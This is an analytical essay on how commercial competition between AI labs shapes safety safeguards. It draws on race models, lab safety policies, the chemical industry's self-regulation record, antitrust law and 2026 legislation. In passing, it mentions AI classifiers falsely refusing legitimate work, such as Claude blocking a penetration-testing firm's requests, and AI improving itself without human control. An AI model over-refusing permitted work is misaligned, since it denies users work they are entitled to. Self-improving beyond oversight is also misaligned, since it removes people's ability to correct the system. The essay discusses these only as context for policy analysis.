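With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety.

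If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(ne), again capped at 1. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, teams in a two-team race take every precaution, but teams in a five-team race each choose s = 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams in the last example can see each other's capabilities, the average chance of disaster rises from zero to about 42 percent, because the teams often find they are nearly level.

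These results depend on strong assumptions: one team wins everything, precautions always slow a team down, no team can make a binding promise, and a disaster hurts everyone equally. The first does not hold in the market for AI models, where a lab that falls behind loses some sales and can win them back with its next model. But the labs' leads over each other are short, and in the theoretical model a short lead is what makes the leader cut its precautions.

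*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) begins with the reasons that customers, courts and regulators already give ordinary companies to make their products safe. Where those reasons are too weak, responsible development becomes a collective action problem, because each company may prefer that all of them take care but be unwilling to do so alone.

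"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely: companies trust each other to cooperate, gain from doing it together, lose little if they cooperate and others don't, gain little by cheating, and lose a lot if nobody cooperates. A lab can change some of these conditions, unlike the enmity between labs in a race. For example, it can build a cheaper classifier so that it loses less if rivals do without one.

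In later models, competition and safety conflict in fewer cases. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers who choose repeatedly between a safe path and a faster, riskier one. If one developer can dominate a field quickly, those who ignore precautions tend to win. But when the risk is very high, developers take precautions out of self-interest, and when it is very low, society gains from letting them hurry. Self-interest leads to a socially undesirable result only between those extremes, so applying a rule to every case could do harm.

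Reducing safety overhead doesn't guarantee more safety either. *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) considers developers who respond to lower overhead by building more powerful systems, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Something like this happened in June 2026, when Anthropic put a Mythos-class model on general sale because it judged its new safeguards strong enough. The safeguards made each request safer, but they also led Anthropic to give many more people access to a more dangerous model.

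### When a lab will act alone

A lab that sells to businesses can lose more sales by adopting a safeguard alone than it would if its competitor adopted it too. For example, two equal labs might each be considering a safeguard that bothers customers as much as a 5 percent price rise. At the elasticities in the earlier example, 1.5 for one lab alone and 0.5 for both together, a lab that adopts the safeguard alone loses 7.5 percent of its sales, two-thirds of which go to the other lab. If both adopt it, each loses 2.5 percent.

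Suppose the safeguard also has some value to the lab that adopts it. It might prevent lawsuits, help to keep employees who care about safety, or serve the company's stated purpose. If that is worth 4 percent of gross profit, the lab's overall gain or loss is:

| | Rival adopts the safeguard | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Lab adopts it | +1.5% | −3.5% |
| Lab doesn't | +5% | 0 |

The lab is 3.5 points better off without the safeguard, whatever the rival does. Both labs reason the same way, so neither adopts it, although each would gain 1.5 percent if both did. A rule that binds both labs solves the problem because either both adopt the safeguard or neither does.

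Whether a voluntary safeguard survives competition depends on how much it is worth to the lab. If it is worth more than 7.5 percent, the lab will adopt it even if its rival doesn't. Between 2.5 and 7.5 percent, the lab needs some assurance that its rival will do the same. Below 2.5 percent, the two labs wouldn't agree to adopt it even together, so if the public needs the safeguard, a government has to impose it.

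Cheap safeguards can mostly survive competition without a common rule. Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers add about 0.8 percent to computing costs, which is 0.3 percent of the price if computing makes up 40 percent of the price. At a price elasticity of 1.5, a lab that passed this on to customers would lose about half a percent of its profit even if no rival screened anything, so a modest fear of lawsuits would justify keeping the classifiers. The calculation leaves out false refusals, which matter much more to a drug company than to a bank.

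### Have rivals copied the leader?

Anthropic's founders bet that one careful company could change how the others behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the aim as showing that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially, and making safety "something on which AI companies compete". He calls this a race to the top. A leading lab can set customers' expectations, work out how to keep a safeguard's overhead low, and publish the method so that rivals have no excuse for not using it.

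Rivals have adopted several safeguards within months of each other:

| Practice | Who moved first | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| A published policy tying safeguards to dangerous abilities | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025 |
| Live screening of a leading model for biological weapons | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic followed in May 2025 |
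| Keeping every customer's prompts for 30 days | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI declined, and Anthropic moved most of the way to OpenAI's design |
| Publishing a record of training progress | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic followed within two weeks |

OpenAI and Anthropic introduced biological screening a month apart, probably because their models were becoming dangerous at about the same time. The timing doesn't prove that either lab copied the other. Anthropic had published its classifier research in early 2025, but OpenAI put a monitor on its o3 model before Anthropic used its own on a new flagship model.

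Governments also helped spread safety policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish one before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its policy a week before the Paris summit, so it may have been responding more to the deadline than to a competitor.

The labs mostly copied cheap safeguards. A policy document costs little, and screening became cheap as the engineering improved. OpenAI wouldn't copy the rule that drove away regulated customers, and it advertised the difference. This fits the example above, in which a lab copies a rival's safeguard only if the safeguard costs it little or benefits it directly.

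Amodei no longer thinks the race to the top is enough. He writes that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's dangers more acute, and that labs must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Dave Karpf agrees with him about commercial incentives. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock-market listing.

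### What the labs' policies allow if a rival cuts corners

The labs' own safety policies anticipate that rivals might not follow. Each of the four below lets other companies' behaviour affect what the lab will do:

| Policy | How competition enters |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
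| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, February 2026 | Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry |
| Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025 | Google may make its adoption of some measures depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, February 2025 | Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, given what is already available |

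OpenAI's clause lets it lower a requirement only after it confirms that the danger has changed, announces the adjustment, and judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than a plain right to match competitors, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

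Anthropic made a larger change. Its earlier policy committed it to pause training if a model's dangerous abilities exceeded its safeguards, although a footnote allowed some flexibility if a rival had already created the same danger. The 2026 revision dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training while competitors carried on wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic instead promised to publish regular risk reports and a plan for its safety work. It left open delaying development if it leads the field and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

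That condition resembles the solution to the race model, where only a team with a comfortable lead can take full precautions. It also makes a delay unlikely in practice, because a closed lab can lose its lead over the others in a week or two.

Google's reasoning is easiest to defend for security against theft. If one lab secures its model's parameters but another lets an equally capable model be stolen, the world gains little from the first lab's spending. The reasoning is weaker for classifiers, because each lab that screens requests at least makes criminals look elsewhere.

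Meta's test can only loosen over time. If another developer releases a model that helps with an attack, Meta's next model no longer uniquely enables that attack, even though it gives attackers a second source of help.

Clauses like these could still support cooperation. In the two-lab example, a lab gains 5 percent by going without a safeguard that its rival has adopted. If the rival responds by dropping the safeguard too, the gain disappears, so a lab that expects this has less reason to cheat. But the threat works only if labs can see what others do. If a rival's safeguard is hard to see, a lab may wrongly assume it doesn't exist and weaken its own, and the rival may then do the same.

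### What happened in the chemical industry

Chemical companies tried a similar approach decades earlier, and economists could measure the results. In the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the industry's main American trade association started a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In its early years the programme had no outside inspectors and no real penalties.

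*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It used the government's inventory of toxic releases, weighted by how harmful each chemical was, to measure whether each plant polluted more than expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

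Perhaps members faced harder problems and would have improved slowly anyway. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used statistical methods meant to separate the effect of membership from the effect of which companies chose to join. They found that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme.

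The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. Companies seem to have followed the codes that protected them and neglected those that protected others. An explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

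If AI labs behave the same way, a voluntary programme will do more to protect their customers' files and accounts than to stop strangers from getting help with a pathogen.

Penalties seem to affect which companies join voluntary programmes. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade-association programmes and found that those without sanctions attracted more polluting companies. The forestry association, which expelled members for breaking its rules, avoided this problem. The chemical industry later required members to obtain certification from outside auditors.

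On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety agreement with President Trump (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent outside evaluator, and give oversight to an independent board committee. By including an outside evaluator, the agreement goes further than the early Responsible Care programme.

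But the accord has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Karpf also criticises the lack of penalties in Amodei's plan for outside monitoring by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Amodei compares this monitoring to banking supervision, but Karpf argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

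### Open-weight and foreign competitors

An agreement among closed labs protects them from losing customers to each other, but not to companies outside it. In the two-lab example, a shared safeguard costs each lab 2.5 percent of its sales because customers have few good alternatives. If open-weight models improve until the labs' combined elasticity reaches 1.2, the safeguard costs each lab 6 percent. That is more than the 4 percent it is worth, so both labs would rather abandon the agreement.

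The gap was about three months in early December 2026, so closed labs still have some protection. They have the least protection against losing the customers whom the safeguards affect most. A penetration-testing firm whose requests Claude keeps blocking will switch to a somewhat weaker model that answers all of them, and an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI will not bring the firm back.

The September accord leaves out important competitors. No Chinese developer signed it, and neither did Amazon, which released an open-weight model two months later. All the signatories except Anthropic have also published open-weight models, and a company that downloads one can remove most of its safeguards.

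Competition is a bigger problem for a limit on capability than for a shared classifier. If closed labs stopped improving their models and everyone else carried on at the same pace, the best open-weight models would catch up in about three months. It might take longer in practice, because open-weight developers learn partly from methods that closed labs publish and, in some cases, from closed models' answers. Nobody knows how much a pause would slow them.

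National law reaches some of these competitors. A government can regulate the cloud companies that host an open-weight model for local businesses, whoever built it. The government can do much less about a firm that runs the model on its own machines, and nothing about a lab in another country that sells only there. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an international treaty, on the grounds that today's training methods don't produce systems that people could trust with great power. The treaty would limit the largest training runs and require checks on the chips that developers use, which is closer to arms control than to product safety.

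### What competition law allows

American and European law both forbid competitors from fixing prices, so Anthropic and OpenAI could not legally agree to raise token prices by 5 percent to fund better screening, even if they spent all the extra revenue on it.

A good cause doesn't exempt an agreement between competitors from US antitrust law. An engineers' association barred its members from quoting prices until a client had chosen an engineer, and argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap, dangerous work. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful, and the Court left that judgement to Congress.

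Antitrust law treats technical standards more leniently. American courts weigh a standard's benefits against any harm to competition, and companies in many industries write safety standards together. A common test for classifiers, or a shared list of attack methods, would be relatively easy to defend. An agreement to refuse certain customers, or to hold back better products, would be much riskier.

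In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler to hold back better systems for cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement. The companies had agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and assured each other that none would clean its exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. A standard that labs present as a minimum could become a maximum in the same way, with no lab offering more than the others.

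*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) concluded that some forms of safety cooperation between AI developers could conflict with competition law unless the developers design them carefully. The companies that signed the September accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The president's support doesn't protect those meetings from antitrust law, since the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal government approval doesn't excuse a price-fixing agreement. Some agreements do have formal protection, such as certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors under the Defense Production Act, and Congress could extend protection to others.

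*White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to pass AI safety laws that don't shield the leading companies from competition. The leading labs can afford compliance costs that would put a smaller rival out of business, so a rule that helps them keep their safeguards may also make them less likely to lose customers.

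### The proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs go beyond common safeguards and agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. But they argue that cautious labs will fall behind without shared rules. Their example is OpenAI's own pause in September, which it made "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

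They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, which it first learns to do in a stage called pretraining. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers give the model text it hasn't seen and record the probability p it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e^loss, where e is about 2.718. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4.

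Labs can't easily improve a model's perplexity score by training it on test questions, and researchers can use perplexity to forecast how strong a model will be. But it has serious weaknesses as a basis for limits on models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, though the models were released almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training, chiefly reinforcement learning, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed GPT-5.2.

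In a similar example from *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on Epoch AI's index, the difference equals about 19 months of progress at the recent pace.

Scores from different labs are also hard to compare because labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one splits it into half as many tokens. That model's loss per token is twice as high, so its perplexity would be 9 if the other model's were 3. Labs could correct for this by measuring loss per letter, but they would still have to agree on which text to use.

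Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. He accepted perplexity as a research tool but objected to basing a limit on it. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica notes that Anthropic also warned that labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

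The proposal also omits details that matter more for competition. Constantin notes that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Responsible Care lacked the same features. Altman presented perplexity as a way to carry out the September accord, but the accord doesn't supply them either.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that can see they are nearly level take fewer precautions. Disclosure could therefore make the race worse if there is no limit, but if there is one, rivals need the same figures to check that nobody is cheating.

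Pachocki's version may also raise fewer problems under competition law than a joint agreement. As Kaplan describes it, each lab would individually adopt a limit and promise not to cross it until the lab could understand and monitor its models well enough. A company is free to hold back its own product, but if labs meet to discuss limits and then announce identical ones, regulators may still treat this as an agreement.

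A limit on capability wouldn't remove competition over safeguards and might intensify it. Labs waiting at the same limit would sell models of similar quality, so a customer could leave a lab with strict safeguards without giving up quality. To prevent that, labs would also need common rules on screening and verification.

### What the law already makes equal

The European Union has the broadest common rules. Under its AI Act, a developer of a very powerful general model must test it, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is powerful enough for these duties to apply if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Any company that offers such a model in the EU has these duties, wherever the company is based and even if the model is open-weight.

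The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $1 billion on revenue of $33 billion, roughly what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. The law has the penalties that voluntary programmes lack, but it doesn't prescribe particular safeguards. An accompanying code of practice gives more detail, but not every company has agreed to all of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

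American law mainly requires disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety policy, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. A similar New York law is due to take effect in January 2027.

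In May 2026 the federal government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their new models before release (CGTN, 2026). Such testing can find dangers that a lab missed, but it depends on the companies continuing to take part.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he wants Congress to go further, proposes principles for legislation, and describes steps Anthropic has already taken towards them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside labs with the same access as employees, a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human control, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Audits and on-site evaluators would make it harder for a lab to save money by ignoring its own policy.

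None of the existing laws sets a maximum rate of false refusals, a minimum standard for classifiers or a rule for how long labs keep prompts, so labs still compete on the burdens customers notice most. A lab that loosens its biology classifier to win drug companies as customers can comply with California's law if its published policy allows the change. In Europe, it would also have to convince the European Commission that the remaining risk was acceptable.
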